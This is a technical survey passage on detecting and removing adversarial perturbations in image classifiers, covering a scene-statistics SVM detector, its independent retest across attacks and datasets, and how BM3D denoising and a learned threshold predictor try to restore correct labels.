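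Two years later, Kherchouche, Fezza and colleagues proposed three detection methods based on scene statistics in *Detection of Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks with Natural Scene Statistics* (2020), and tested them on four attacks and three datasets. A second conference paper, *Natural Scene Statistics for Detecting Adversarial Examples in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), followed two months later and presented a single classifier, also tested on four attacks and three datasets. Aldahdooh and colleagues list the attacks on the 2020 detector as FGSM, CW, BIM (a version of PGD without the random start) and DeepFool, which searches for the smallest change that moves an image across the classifier's decision boundary. They describe its success against CW as limited on ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs, where it had a detection rate of 84% and a false positive rate of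 6.2%.

The 2021 detector, the first stage of the Kherchouche pipeline, feeds the 18 features to a support vector machine (SVM). An SVM treats each image as a point, here with 18 coordinates, and looks for the boundary that separates two groups of points with the widest margin. A function called a kernel lets the boundary curve. Kherchouche and colleagues chose the sigmoid kernel,

K(u, v) = tanh(γ u·v + r),

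where u and v are the feature lists of two images, and γ and r are settings. For each dataset they trained the SVM on 1,000 clean images and 1,000 PGD versions of them. It never received an FGSM or CW image during training.

In the paper's tests, the detector caught 100% of FGSM, PGD and CW images on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet it caught 100% of FGSM and PGD images and 98% of CW images. The false positive rates were 1.9% on MNIST, 2.0% on CIFAR-10 and 2.3% on Tiny-ImageNet, and the AUC was above 0.997 in every case.

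The test set contained only attacks that had fooled the classifier, and none of those attacks targeted the detector. The attacks were also fairly similar to the training data. FGSM and PGD had the same L∞ budget, so both could shift nearly every pixel by a similar amount. Kherchouche and colleagues say they tested the detector under the same conditions as the whole defence, which would mean high-confidence CW attacks, with κ at 20 or 50.

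### The retest

In a review, Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the 2020 detector more broadly, comparing it with seven others. Three of the review's four authors, Hamidouche, Fezza and Déforges, had helped develop the detector, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain poor results.

Their datasets were MNIST, CIFAR-10, Tiny-ImageNet and SVHN, a set of about 99,000 small colour photographs of house-number digits. In addition to the attacks already described, they used several that work quite differently:

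- JSMA changes the few pixels that most affect the classifier's output.
- The Square attack adds coloured squares at random positions to make the classifier less accurate.
- HopSkipJump estimates the direction of the decision boundary by querying the classifier.
- The spatial attack rotates and shifts the image.
- The pixel attack uses an evolutionary search to find a few pixels to change.

On CIFAR-10 the detector flagged 87.59% of FGSM images at 8/255, 52.16% of BIM images at 8/255 and 5.32% of PGD images with an L1 budget of 5. It also flagged 6.56% of clean images, slightly more than its rate on the PGD images, so it was no better than chance against that attack.

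The table below gives the detection rates on all four datasets. For FGSM, BIM and PGD, it gives the rates at the smallest budget tested, which for the L∞ versions is 32/255 on MNIST and 8/255 on the other three datasets.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (false positive rate) | 0.0% | 6.6% | 0.5% | 21.8% |
| FGSM, L∞ | 100.0% | 87.6% | 99.0% | 83.7% |
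| BIM, L∞ | 100.0% | 52.2% | 92.1% | 33.1% |
| PGD, L∞ | 100.0% | 57.1% | 95.5% | 58.2% |
| PGD, L2 | 62.4% | 7.4% | 0.4% | 21.4% |
| PGD, L1 | 65.3% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 19.7% |
| CW, L∞ | 2.5% | 27.5% | 11.0% | 32.4% |
| DeepFool | 98.5% | 50.2% | 58.8% | 27.2% |
| JSMA | 0.0% | 47.1% | 90.2% | 17.0% |
| Square | 87.6% | 1.5% | 33.4% | 95.0% |
| HopSkipJump | 99.9% | 21.4% | 57.6% | 60.2% |
| Spatial | 12.3% | 31.7% | 99.9% | 0.1% |
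| Pixel | 15.8% | 36.6% | 81.3% | 17.2% |

At these budgets, the detector classifies L1 and L2 PGD images as clean on all three colour datasets. Stronger L∞ attacks are much easier to detect. At 16/255, the detection rate for PGD is 93.2% on CIFAR-10, almost 100% on SVHN and 83.7% on Tiny-ImageNet.

The black-box attacks in the last four rows do not follow this pattern. The Square attack used budgets between 32/255 and 80/255, far larger than those of PGD in the table, yet the detector flagged only 1.5% of its images on CIFAR-10, a lower rate than for clean images. One possible reason is that PGD makes an image noisier, while Square's flat, sharp-edged squares may push the features in the opposite direction, as blur does. An SVM trained on PGD could then place the Square images far on the clean side of its decision boundary. But this does not explain why the detector caught 95% of Square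 images on Tiny-ImageNet.

The spatial attack on Tiny-ImageNet produced a similarly odd result. The detector flagged 0.1% of rotated images and 21.8% of clean ones. Rotating a small image averages nearby pixels, which smooths out noise. Aldahdooh and colleagues suspect that noise causes most of the false alarms on this dataset. If so, rotation would remove them.

The reviewers also made attacks on substitute networks and transferred them to the target. For the attacks in both tests, the average detection rate rose from 81.5% to 85.6% on MNIST and from 47.8% to 53.5% on Tiny-ImageNet. It fell from 48.0% to 46.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 52.0% to 51.1% on SVHN. One would expect small differences, because the detector uses only pixels and does not use the network under attack.

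Most of the other detectors also performed poorly. On the CIFAR-10 attacks made with access to the classifier, the scene-statistics detector ranked fourth of eight, with an average detection rate of 47.9%. The best detector, NIC, which checks the activity of each layer of the network, averaged 78.7% with a false positive rate of 10.1%. LID came second with 67.1%, but it had an easier task because the reviewers trained it separately on each attack.

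### Explaining the gap

Much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from the size of the perturbations. An L∞ budget of 8/255 lets every value in an image change by up to 8 grey levels. On a CIFAR-10 image, an L1 budget of 5 allows an average change of 5/3,072, or about 0.4 of a grey level. In the smooth area from the earlier example, changing every pixel by 0.4 lowers the correlation from 0.70 to 0.67, a drop that ordinary differences between scenes could easily hide. An L2 budget of 0.25 allows a typical change of just over one grey level. On MNIST, the smallest L2 budget allows about 9 grey levels per pixel, and the detection rate rose from 62.4% at that budget to 98.6% when the budget doubled.

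These faint changes are still effective attacks. PGD with an L2 budget of 0.25 lowers the CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 89.1% to 14.0%, and the detector catches only 7.4% of the images that fool the classifier. Aldahdooh and colleagues believe the detector would give very good results if it were also trained on other attacks. That might help with the Square attack, which leaves a strong trace unlike those in the detector's training data, but it is less likely to help when the perturbation barely affects the 18 features.

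The confidence setting probably explains part of the gap for CW. The reviewers ran the standard attack with κ = 0, and detection on CIFAR-10 was 27.5%. It rose to 40.9% and 65.1% against high-confidence versions, which also used a different norm.

Neither explanation covers PGD with an L∞ budget. Kherchouche and colleagues report 100% detection on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.03. The reviewers found 57.1% at a nearly identical budget of 8/255, even though their training data included PGD images with that budget.

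The mixture of training images may be one reason the detector misses weak attacks. The reviewers divided the clean images into six groups and attacked each with a different budget, from 0.03125 to 0.5, so about five-sixths of the attacks were stronger than 8/255. Training mostly on strong attacks may place the detector's boundary too far from the clean images to catch weak ones. Kherchouche and colleagues do not give the budget of their training images. *A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (2023) describes another retest, in which the detector was trained with a single small budget for each dataset, 0.03125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.0625 for SVHN.

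Kherchouche and colleagues also attacked a different CIFAR-10 classifier, with an accuracy of 98.5%, while the reviewers attacked a simpler one with an accuracy of 89.1%. The detector never uses the classifier, but the classifier's gradient determines the pattern of the perturbation. The transferred attacks suggest that the choice of classifier can greatly affect detection. When the reviewers made BIM images for SVHN on a substitute that differed from the target by one added layer, detection at 8/255 fell from 92.1% to 32.0%. For PGD, it rose slightly, from 95.5% to 97.0%. Perhaps PGD's random start, which BIM lacks, leaves some noise that does not depend on the network.

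Differences in implementation, including the choice of the constant C in the MSCN formula, may also help explain why the false positive rate on Tiny-ImageNet was 2.3% in one paper and 21.8% in the other. Aldahdooh and colleagues blame noisy images in the training data, but Kherchouche and colleagues used the same dataset.

Even the retest may overstate how well the detector works on new images, because its training and test images may have overlapped. For LID and one other method, the reviewers trained on 70% of the images and tested on the remaining 30%. They describe no such split for the scene-statistics detector and say they trained it on all the successful attacks on the test data.

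### Unfamiliar attacks

Other tests support the view that a detector of this kind recognizes mainly attacks similar to the one it was trained on. *Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) trained several detectors on the single-step attack alone and tested them on others. The detector labeled NS, apparently the one based on natural statistics, generalized only to BIM and an automated form of PGD, which are both repeated versions of the single-step attack.

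Granese, Picot and colleagues (2022), in *MEAD*, showed with a toy example that changing even the attacker's objective can lower a detector's accuracy. They trained a small classifier on two clusters of points, then used PGD either to push points into the other class's region or to push them towards the region where the classifier was least certain. An SVM trained to detect the first kind of attack was 71% accurate on it and 62% accurate on the second. An SVM trained on the second kind was 87% accurate on it and 63% accurate on the first. Training on both kinds gave 66.3% accuracy on the first and 79.8% on the second.

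Granese and colleagues therefore propose a stricter score. They attack each image in many ways, discard the attempts that fail to fool the classifier, and count a detection only if the detector flags every remaining version. If a detector catches each of 13 attacks 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it catches all 13 on only about 51% of images. Misses usually overlap, so the real score would be higher, but still well below the average for single attacks. Granese and colleagues report that the leading detectors score poorly on this measure.

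*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (2024) describes the scene-statistics detector as the best overall of the existing detectors against simultaneous attacks, and as the best under the L∞ norm, where the number of simultaneous attacks is largest. The L∞ result fits the retest, in which the detector caught L∞ attacks most reliably. The detector also trains quickly, in three and a half minutes.

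*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a wider range of pixel features and reports better generalization. It computes 51 numbers for each image. Nine describe the image's frequency content, 39 describe the strength and direction of its brightness gradients, and two describe its edges and texture. The last measures how far the image lies from a reference set of normal images. Small classifiers with 1,000 to 30,000 parameters then use these numbers to classify the image as normal or adversarial.

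The attacks were FGSM, PGD, CW and DAmageNet, a collection of ready-made adversarial images. Detection accuracy was between 97.8% and 99.75% when the training and test attacks were the same, and between 86.17% and 99.6% when they differed. The results suggest that pixel statistics can generalize better than the retest implies, at least across these attacks.

### Harmless noise and compression

The claim that an attack looks different from harmless damage has the least support. Random noise of ±8 lowers the correlation between neighbouring pixels exactly as much as a perturbation of ±8 with independent signs. A classifier usually still labels the noisy image correctly, so flagging it would be a false alarm. The features can separate attacks from noise only if real perturbations have a pattern that random noise lacks.

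Neither Kherchouche and colleagues nor Aldahdooh and colleagues tested the detector on clean images with added noise or compression. The detector might mistake this damage for an attack, since its features come from BRISQUE, which uses them to measure such damage. An SVM trained only on clean and PGD images has no examples from which to learn the difference.

Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest adding noisy images to the training data and labelling them as clean. The training procedure for LID already does this, with noise about as large as the perturbation. If training the scene-statistics detector this way reduced false alarms on noisy images while detection of attacks stayed high, its features would have to contain some trace specific to attacks. If detection fell too, the detector would have been relying on noise.

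*Effective and Robust Detection of Adversarial Examples via Benford-Fourier Coefficients* (2020) compared the coefficients of clean, noisy and adversarial images with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two samples could plausibly come from the same distribution. There was no significant difference between clean and harmlessly noisy images, but a clear one between clean and adversarial images. However, the paper computed the coefficients from the network's responses, so the result does not carry over to a detector that uses only pixels. A network can respond almost normally to random noise that is obvious in the pixel statistics.

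Compression poses a related problem, because many real images pass through JPEG before they reach a classifier. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) treats surviving compression and avoiding automatic detection as separate requirements for a practical attack. It describes frequency-based detection as highly effective against leading black-box attacks, including some that alter pixels directly. Compression could still hurt a detector that relies on pixel statistics. It changes the features of clean images, which may cause false alarms if the detector was trained on uncompressed images. It also discards faint detail, which may remove much of the trace an attack leaves, even when enough of the perturbation survives to fool the classifier.

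### Looking at the network instead of the pixels

Steganalysis, the search for messages hidden in images, also works with pixels and looks for similarly faint changes. Its features typically count how often particular combinations of differences between neighbouring pixels occur, which can require hundreds or thousands of counts. The 18 scene-statistics features summarise an image much more coarsely, so they need less training data but can miss a pattern that leaves the overall shape of the histograms intact.

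Other detectors use the classifier's internal activity. In *Adversarial Examples Detection in Deep Networks with Convolutional Filter Statistics* (2016), Li and Li computed statistics from the outputs of a network's convolutional layers and passed them through a series of simple classifiers. Their detector also caught images made by an evolutionary algorithm, though it was not trained on them. Those images were an easy test of generalization because they differed greatly from normal ones even in the network's first layer. Aldahdooh and colleagues note that the method performs badly on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

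Feature squeezing relies on the classifier's predictions. It simplifies the image, for example by smoothing it or reducing the number of colours, and flags it if the prediction changes too much. In the retest on CIFAR-10, feature squeezing generally did well where the scene-statistics detector did poorly, and vice versa.

| Input, CIFAR-10 | Scene statistics | Feature squeezing |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images (false positive rate) | 6.6% | 5.1% |
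| PGD, L1 budget of 5 | 5.3% | 75.6% |
| PGD, L2 budget of 0.25 | 7.4% | 73.6% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 8/255 | 57.1% | 8.2% |
| PGD, L∞ budget of 16/255 | 93.2% | 0.2% |

A faint perturbation hardly changes the pixel statistics, but a little smoothing is often enough to change the classifier's prediction. A strong perturbation clearly changes the pixel statistics, but the prediction stays wrong after smoothing. A system that flagged an image when either detector did would catch at least 73% of the adversarial images in three of the four PGD tests and at least 57% in the other. Its false positive rate would be between 6.6% and 11.6%, depending on how much the detectors' false alarms overlap.

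## How block-matching denoising works

When the Kherchouche detector flags an image, the pipeline passes it to a denoiser called BM3D (block-matching and 3D filtering). BM3D finds patches of the image that look alike, stacks them and removes the small differences between them. Its designers built it for camera noise, and it uses no information about the classifier or the attack. Whether it removes a perturbation therefore depends largely on how much the perturbation varies across the stacked patches.

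### Non-local means

Averaging pixels that have the same true brightness reduces noise. If 16 such pixels have independent noise with a standard deviation of 8, the noise in their average has a standard deviation of 8/√16 = 2. The difficulty is finding such pixels. Averaging each pixel with its neighbours works in a clear sky but blurs edges, because the pixels on either side of an edge differ in brightness.

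In 2005, Buades, Coll and Morel, in *A non-local algorithm for image denoising*, proposed averaging pixels whose surroundings look alike, even if they are far apart. Their method, non-local means, gives pixel i the value

NL(i) = Σ w(i, j) · v(j), with w(i, j) = exp(−‖v(Nᵢ) − v(Nⱼ)‖² / h²) / Z(i).

Here v(j) is the noisy brightness of pixel j, Nᵢ is the 7 × 7 patch around pixel i, and Z(i) makes the weights add up to 1. Differences near the centres of the patches contribute more to the distance between them. The setting h controls how quickly the weight falls as the distance grows, and Buades and colleagues set it to ten times the standard deviation of the noise. For a pixel on the edge of a roof, the largest weights go to other pixels along that edge.

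The comparison works even though the patches are noisy. Independent noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² to the expected squared distance between every pair of patches, so on average the most similar patches still have the smallest distances. On a standard test portrait, non-local means had a mean squared error of 68, while four filters that average only nearby pixels had errors between 110 and 129.

Averaging patches that are similar but not identical blends their real differences. Using more patches reduces the noise but not this error. *Image Denoising by Sparse 3-D Transform-Domain Collaborative Filtering* (Dabov, Foi and colleagues, 2007) introduced BM3D, which replaces the average with a filter that produces a separate estimate for every patch in the group.

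### The first pass

Lebrun (2012), in *An Analysis and Implementation of the BM3D Image Denoising Method*, published an open version of the algorithm and tested its settings one by one. With his default values for a grayscale image with pixel values from 0 to 255 and noise of up to 40, the first pass works as follows:

1. Take an 8 × 8 reference patch P.
2. Compare it with every patch Q in a 39 × 39 search window, using the average squared difference per pixel, d(P, Q) = ‖P − Q‖² / 64.
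3. Keep the patches whose distance is at most 2,500, up to a maximum of the 16 closest. P is always one of them.
4. Stack these patches into a three-dimensional group.
5. Apply a 3D transform to the group.
6. Set every coefficient at or below the denoising threshold, λ3D, to zero.
7. Invert the transform, which gives a cleaned version of every patch in the group, and return each one to its original position.
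8. Move three pixels along and repeat. At the end, average the overlapping estimates of each pixel.

A distance limit of 2,500 is generous, since it corresponds to a typical difference of 50 grey levels per pixel. In one of Lebrun's tests, raising the limit from 600 to 2,500 did not change the result. In many groups, the cap of 16 patches determines which patches remain.

The limit causes trouble in very noisy images. Two patches that would be identical without noise have an expected distance of 2σ², which exceeds 2,500 once σ passes about 35. Dabov and colleagues saw quality fall sharply at a σ of about 40 and attributed this to wrong groupings. Above that level, they use larger patches and remove small coefficients from them before the comparison.

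**The transform** has two parts. A 2D transform describes each patch as a mixture of 64 fixed patterns, from uniform brightness to fine detail, and each coefficient gives the amount of one pattern. A 1D transform then combines the matching coefficients from all the patches. If four patches have coefficients a, b, c and d for the same pattern, the Walsh-Hadamard transform that Lebrun uses gives

The orthonormal Hadamard transform converts four values a, b, c and d into the coefficients (a + b + c + d)/2, (a + b − c − d)/2, (a − b + c − d)/2 and (a − b − c + d)/2.

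The first result describes what the patches have in common, and the other three describe how they differ. Dividing by 2, the square root of the number of patches, keeps the sum of the squares and the standard deviation of independent noise unchanged. Dabov and colleagues use a Haar transform across the patches, which gives the same first result but calculates the differences another way.

Similar patches need only a few large coefficients to describe their content, whereas noise spreads evenly over all 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 of them. Setting the small ones to zero therefore removes most of the noise and little of the picture. This operation, hard thresholding, is

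γ(x) = 0 if |x| ≤ λ3D, and γ(x) = x otherwise.

The default threshold is λ3D = 2.7σ, as in the original method. (Lebrun uses λ3D for the multiple 2.7 alone.) Gaussian noise exceeds 2.7 standard deviations about 0.7% of the time, so roughly seven coefficients in a full group of pure noise would exceed the threshold.

Lebrun compared multiples from 2.5 to 3.2 by their peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), which is 20 log₁₀(255 / root mean squared error), in decibels (dB). A rise of 3 dB means the mean squared error has roughly halved. At a noise deviation of 20, the multiple of 2.7 scored highest, at 30.97 dB, and the others were within 0.15 dB.

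**The averaging** in the last step combines many estimates. A 32 × 32 image has 81 reference patches at steps of three pixels. If each one has a full group of 16, every pixel receives 81 estimates on average. The result for pixel x is

u(x) = Σ w_P · u_{Q,P}(x) / Σ w_P,

where u_{Q,P}(x) is the estimate from patch Q in the group of reference patch P, and the sums cover all the estimates of that pixel. The weight w_P is 1 divided by the number of coefficients that survived in the group. Suppose a smooth group with 5 surviving coefficients puts a pixel at 100, and a group containing an edge, with 50, puts it at 110. The weighted average is 100.9. Lebrun found that these weights raised the PSNR by only 0.1 to 0.4 dB in the first pass, though they visibly reduced false ripples around edges.

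### A faint detail in 16 patches

Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 8, so the threshold is 2.7 × 8 = 21.6, and a faint texture has a coefficient of 10 in each of 16 similar patches. Thresholding a single patch would erase the texture, because 10 is less than 21.6. Transforming the patches as a group combines their coefficients into one of 16 × 10 / √16 = 40, which survives. Inverting the transform turns the 40 back into 10 in each patch.

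The noise in the common coefficient still has a standard deviation of 8, so grouping raises the ratio of detail to noise from 1.25 to 5. Noise would push the common coefficient of 40 below the threshold only about 1% of the time. In an 8 × 8 patch, a coefficient of 10 corresponds to a pattern with a typical strength of 10/8 = 1.25 grey levels, so BM3D can preserve texture much fainter than the noise covering it.

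| Patches in the group | Common coefficient for a shared detail of 10 | Shared detail needed to pass the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | More than 21.6 |
| 2 | 14.1 | More than 15.3 |
| 4 | 20 | More than 10.8 |
| 8 | 28.3 | More than 7.6 |
| 16 | 40 | More than 5.4 |

If only one of the 16 patches contains the detail, the Walsh-Hadamard transform spreads the value of 10 across 16 coefficients of size 2.5, and thresholding erases them all.

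Experiments by Dabov and colleagues support the idea that denoising depends mostly on the similarity between patches. When they replaced all the 2D patterns except the uniform one with random patterns, the PSNR fell by just 0.1 to 0.4 dB. But the differences between patches also matter. When Lebrun averaged the patches, which discards those differences, the PSNR was 29.54 dB at a noise deviation of 20, compared with 31.41 dB for thresholding.

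### The second pass

The first pass produces a cleaned image, which BM3D uses as a guide for filtering the noisy image again. It repeats the search for similar patches on the cleaned image, where noise is less likely to cause false matches. The distance limit falls to 400, and a group can contain up to 32 patches. BM3D then builds two groups of patches from the matched positions, one from the cleaned image and one from the noisy image.

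After transforming both groups, BM3D multiplies each noisy coefficient by

ω = B² / (B² + σ²),

where B is the matching coefficient of the clean group. This is a Wiener filter, which weakens a coefficient according to how much of it is probably noise. With σ = 8, the factor is 0.96 for B = 40, 0.5 for B = 8 and 0.06 for B = 2. Hard thresholding, by contrast, either keeps a coefficient in full or removes it. BM3D then inverts the transform and averages the overlapping estimates as before, with weights of 1/Σω².

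Because the second pass returns to the noisy image, it can recover some of the detail lost in the first. In Lebrun's tests, it raised the PSNR from 33.65 to 34.27 dB at a noise standard deviation of 20, and from 29.41 to 30.47 dB at 40. When he guided the Wiener filter with the noise-free image instead of the first estimate, the PSNR reached 36.99 dB at a deviation of 20, so a better first estimate could improve the result considerably.

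### Which perturbations survive

Suppose an attacker raises or lowers every pixel's brightness by 8 grey levels, the L∞ budget of 8/255 used in many attacks. In an 8 × 8 patch, the squared changes sum to 64 × 8² = 4,096. A transform that preserves this sum spreads it over 64 coefficients, so their typical size is √(4,096/64) = 8, the same as for noise with a standard deviation of 8. If the changes vary independently from patch to patch, the coefficients keep this typical size after the transform across the group, and the threshold of 21.6 removes nearly all of them.

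If the perturbation has the same coefficient of 8 in all 16 patches, the common coefficient is 16 × 8 / √16 = 32. This survives the first pass, and the inverse transform returns 8 to every patch. If the second pass groups the same 16 patches, its Wiener factor is 32²/(32² + 8²) = 0.94, which leaves about 7.5 of the original 8. BM3D removes what differs between similar patches, whether or not it is adversarial, so with the same settings it would erase a genuine detail with a coefficient of 10 that appeared in only one patch.

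The search for similar patches can make this worse. Adding the same perturbation to two patches doesn't change the distance between them, but independent changes of ±8 increase it by 2 × 8² = 128 on average. Among otherwise equally similar patches, BM3D is therefore more likely to select those with matching perturbations.

Perfect repetition is a limiting case, because a classifier's gradient also depends on the rest of the image and on where the patches are, so it can differ between two similar patches. If the coefficient is +8 in some patches and −8 in the others, at least 14 of the 16 must have the same sign for the common coefficient to pass 21.6. If the perturbation is twice as strong and the threshold stays the same, 11 are enough.

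A perturbation can also survive without repetition if it changes a coefficient that is already large. Suppose an edge gives a group a common coefficient of 400, and the perturbation adds 8. Hard thresholding keeps the full value of 408. Random noise in large coefficients also survives, but it is no more likely to affect the coefficients that influence the classifier than any others.

The small images in the Kherchouche tests make grouping harder. A CIFAR-10 image has room for only 16 non-overlapping 8 × 8 patches, and the default search window is larger than the whole image. A full group will usually contain overlapping patches, so the same altered pixels appear in several of them. Dabov and colleagues allow overlaps but note that they make the noise within a group correlated, which they ignore. The calculations above are therefore approximate for CIFAR-10.

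A small picture may also contain few patches that closely resemble each other. *Training Deep Learning Based Denoisers without Ground Truth Data* (2018) reports that BM3D works best on images with repeated patterns and flat areas, and less well on detailed images with little repetition. Lebrun observed that BM3D often flattens very fine texture, such as skin.

### Colour images

For colour images, BM3D first separates brightness (luminance) from colour (chrominance). Dabov and colleagues convert the red, green and blue values to

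Y = (R + G + B)/3, U = (R − B)/2 and V = (R − 2G + B)/4.

BM3D searches for similar patches only in the luminance channel Y, then uses the resulting groups to filter each of the three channels separately. Y has less noise relative to its content than U or V and contains most of the edges and texture. Patches with similar luminance usually have similar colours. In one set of tests, this version scored 0.3 to 0.8 dB higher than filtering red, green and blue independently. It also takes about a third less time than three separate runs, because the search accounts for roughly half the work.

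The conversion changes the noise level by a different amount in each channel, so each channel needs its own threshold. If the original channels each have independent noise with a standard deviation of 8, the standard deviations in Y, U and V are about 4.6, 5.7 and 4.9.

An attacker can change an image's colours without affecting which patches BM3D groups together, because BM3D matches patches using only Y. For example, raising red by 8 and lowering green by 8 adds 4 to U and 6 to V but leaves Y unchanged. BM3D still filters U and V, so it can remove such a change where it varies between patches.

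### The noise model

BM3D assumes zero-mean Gaussian noise that is independent at each pixel and has a known variance that is the same across the image. An adversarial perturbation can violate all of these assumptions. For example, changes to neighbouring pixels may be correlated, and the defender does not know how strong the changes are.

The user has to supply σ, and any error in it changes the threshold. If the true σ is 8 but the user enters 4, the threshold falls to 10.8 and about 18% of pure noise coefficients survive, instead of 0.7%. If the user enters 16, the threshold rises to 43.2, which erases even the detail shared by 16 patches in the earlier example. *A Mixture of Experts Foundation Model for Scanning Electron Microscopy Image Analysis* (2026) estimates σ for each microscope image by subtracting a smoothed copy and measuring the spread of what remains. The Kherchouche pipeline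 chooses its threshold with a method designed for attacked images.

BM3D can make an image worse when the noise does not fit its noise model. In *Self-supervised denoising of raw tomography detector data for improved image reconstruction* (2025), BM3D lowered the PSNR by a median of 0.88 dB on the raw detector data and 4.32 dB on the reconstructed images.

Later versions relax some of the assumptions. Mäkinen, Azzari and Foi (2020), in *Collaborative Filtering of Correlated Noise*, extended the method to noise that is correlated between pixels in the same way throughout the image. Their version calculates the exact strength of this noise in each transform coefficient, whereas earlier methods used approximations designed for single patches. The user still has to specify the correlation, which would be difficult for an unknown attack.

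### Running time

BM3D's running time grows in proportion to the number of pixels. In tests by Dabov and colleagues in 2007, it took 4.1 seconds to denoise a 256 × 256 grayscale image and 7.6 seconds for a colour one, on a 1.5 GHz laptop processor. At the same rate, a 32 × 32 colour image would take about 0.12 seconds. A faster setting cut the time for the grayscale image to 0.7 seconds and lowered the PSNR by 0.05 to 0.2 dB at moderate noise levels.

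Moving the reference patch three pixels at a time in each direction, instead of one, reduces the number of groups by a factor of nine. The original developers still maintain the software. Tampere University's *Image and video denoising by sparse 3D transform-domain collaborative filtering* lists a Matlab version from March 2025, free for non-profit education and research.

### Comparison with learned denoisers

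Neural networks trained on pairs of noisy and clean images now remove noise better than BM3D. Two such networks are DnCNN, an early convolutional denoiser, and DRUNet, a later network that also receives the noise level as an input. *Stabilizing Deep Reconstruction Operators with Contractive Anchoring* (2026) gives the following PSNR values for 68 colour photographs with added Gaussian noise.

| Noise deviation | BM3D | DnCNN | DRUNet |
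|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37.48 dB | 39.80 dB | 40.54 dB |
| 15 | 31.01 dB | 33.55 dB | 33.96 dB |
| 25 | 28.30 dB | 30.87 dB | 31.00 dB |

DRUNet leads BM3D by 2.7 to 3.1 dB, so its mean squared error is about half as large. If the BM3D results come from filtering each colour channel separately, the version that matches patches on luminance would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

BM3D used to compare well with newer methods on real photographs. For *Benchmarking Denoising Algorithms with Real Photographs*, Plötz and Roth (2017) photographed 50 scenes with four consumer cameras and paired each noisy image with a nearly noise-free one of the same scene. BM3D beat several newer methods that had seemed better on artificial noise, including NCSR, WNNM and TNRD. The variance of real camera noise changes with brightness, unlike that of the artificial noise in earlier tests. *Identity Enhanced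 Residual Image Denoising* (2020) still listed BM3D at 34.51 dB on this benchmark, just above the neural network FFDNet at 34.40 dB and well above a colour version of DnCNN at 32.43 dB.

Newer networks have reversed that result. *DiNAT-IR* (2025) compared denoisers on real noise. BM3D and DnCNN both scored below 26 dB, while the best network, Restormer, reached 40.02 dB. These figures are not directly comparable with the 2020 ones.

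Some recent networks still use BM3D's structure. The network in *Learned Nonlocal Feature Matching and Filtering for RAW Image Denoising* (Sánchez-Beeckman and Buades, 2026) follows the same sequence of matching, filtering and combining, but works on learned features instead of raw pixels. *Deep Unfolded BM3D* (2025) turns the algorithm into a trainable network. At the highest noise level tested, this network reached 24.15 dB, compared with 17.79 dB for ordinary BM3D and 20.47 dB for a standard network without the BM3D structure. It was also faster than ordinary BM3D.

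All these comparisons measure how closely the denoised output matches the clean image when the noise is simulated or comes from a camera. A classifier can respond strongly to a change that barely affects the PSNR, so a higher score does not guarantee that a denoiser will restore more correct labels.

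## Restoring the correct label by denoising

The Kherchouche pipeline works only if BM3D restores the correct label. A filter can make an image look cleaner, or bring it closer to the original, without restoring the label, and it can restore the label while moving the image further from the original.

The pipeline needs a filter that restores the correct label, even if the filtered picture is further from the original than the attacked one. Suppose PGD changes every value in a picture of a horse by 8 grey levels, giving a PSNR of 30.1 dB, and the classifier now labels it a deer. One filter halves the typical error to 4 grey levels and raises the PSNR to 36.1 dB, but the label is still "deer". Another filter smooths away the perturbation along with some of the horse's coat. The typical error grows to 10 grey levels and the PSNR falls to 28.1 dB, but the label returns to "horse".

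The denoised images that Kherchouche and colleagues show are slightly blurred. The classifier correctly labels the denoised versions of four CIFAR-10 images with 75% to 84% confidence.

### Too little filtering and too much

An adversarial perturbation can do harm at a strength where camera noise would not matter. In the earlier example of a linear model, the attack raised the total by about 9.2, while random noise of the same strength shifted it by only 0.17. If a filter shrank every change to a tenth of its size, the perturbation would still add 0.92, more than five times the effect of the random noise before filtering.

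A deep network can also amplify any perturbation the filter leaves behind. *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) compared a network's internal responses to clean and attacked photographs. The perturbation was small in the pixels but produced strong responses in parts of the image with no relevant content, and such disturbances grow from layer to layer.

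Stronger filtering can remove more of a perturbation, but it also removes some of the detail that the classifier needs. Suppose that in a group of 16 similar patches, as in the earlier BM3D examples, a texture shared by all the patches has a common coefficient of 40, and a perturbation repeated in all of them in a different pattern has one of 32. A threshold between 32 and 40 removes the perturbation and keeps the texture, while a lower one keeps both and a higher one removes both. If the attacker makes the perturbation 50% stronger, its coefficient rises to 48, and no threshold can remove it without also removing the texture.

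### Predicting the threshold

The right threshold therefore depends on the attack and on the picture. Kherchouche and colleagues train a small convolutional network for each dataset to predict it from the attacked image. The MNIST network returns one value of λ3D, and the CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet networks return three, one for each colour channel.

To obtain training targets, they searched for good thresholds by trial:

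1. Attack images with PGD at several budgets.
2. Denoise each attacked image with thresholds from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.125.
3. Keep the results that the classifier labels correctly.
4. Among these, pick the one most similar to the clean original, and record its threshold as the target.

They trained the predictor on 10,000 PGD images, minimizing the mean squared error between its output and the targets. They chose PGD because networks trained on PGD images tend to resist other attacks too, but that finding concerns training classifiers and may not hold for predicting thresholds.

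The measure of similarity in the last step is structural similarity (SSIM), which compares two images window by window. For a window a in one image and the matching window b in the other,

SSIM(a, b) = [(2μₐμᵦ + C₁)(2σₐᵦ + C₂)] / [(μₐ² + μᵦ² + C₁)(σₐ² + σᵦ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance and σₐᵦ is the covariance between the two windows. The stabilizing constants C₁ and C₂ are usually 6.5 and 58.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255. The score for the whole image is the average over all windows, and identical images score 1.

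The table below gives the formula's results for the earlier examples of sky and grass, which have standard deviations of 2 and 30 grey levels. It compares each clean area with two copies, one in which an attack has shifted each pixel independently up or down by 8 levels, and one that a filter has flattened to a uniform tone.

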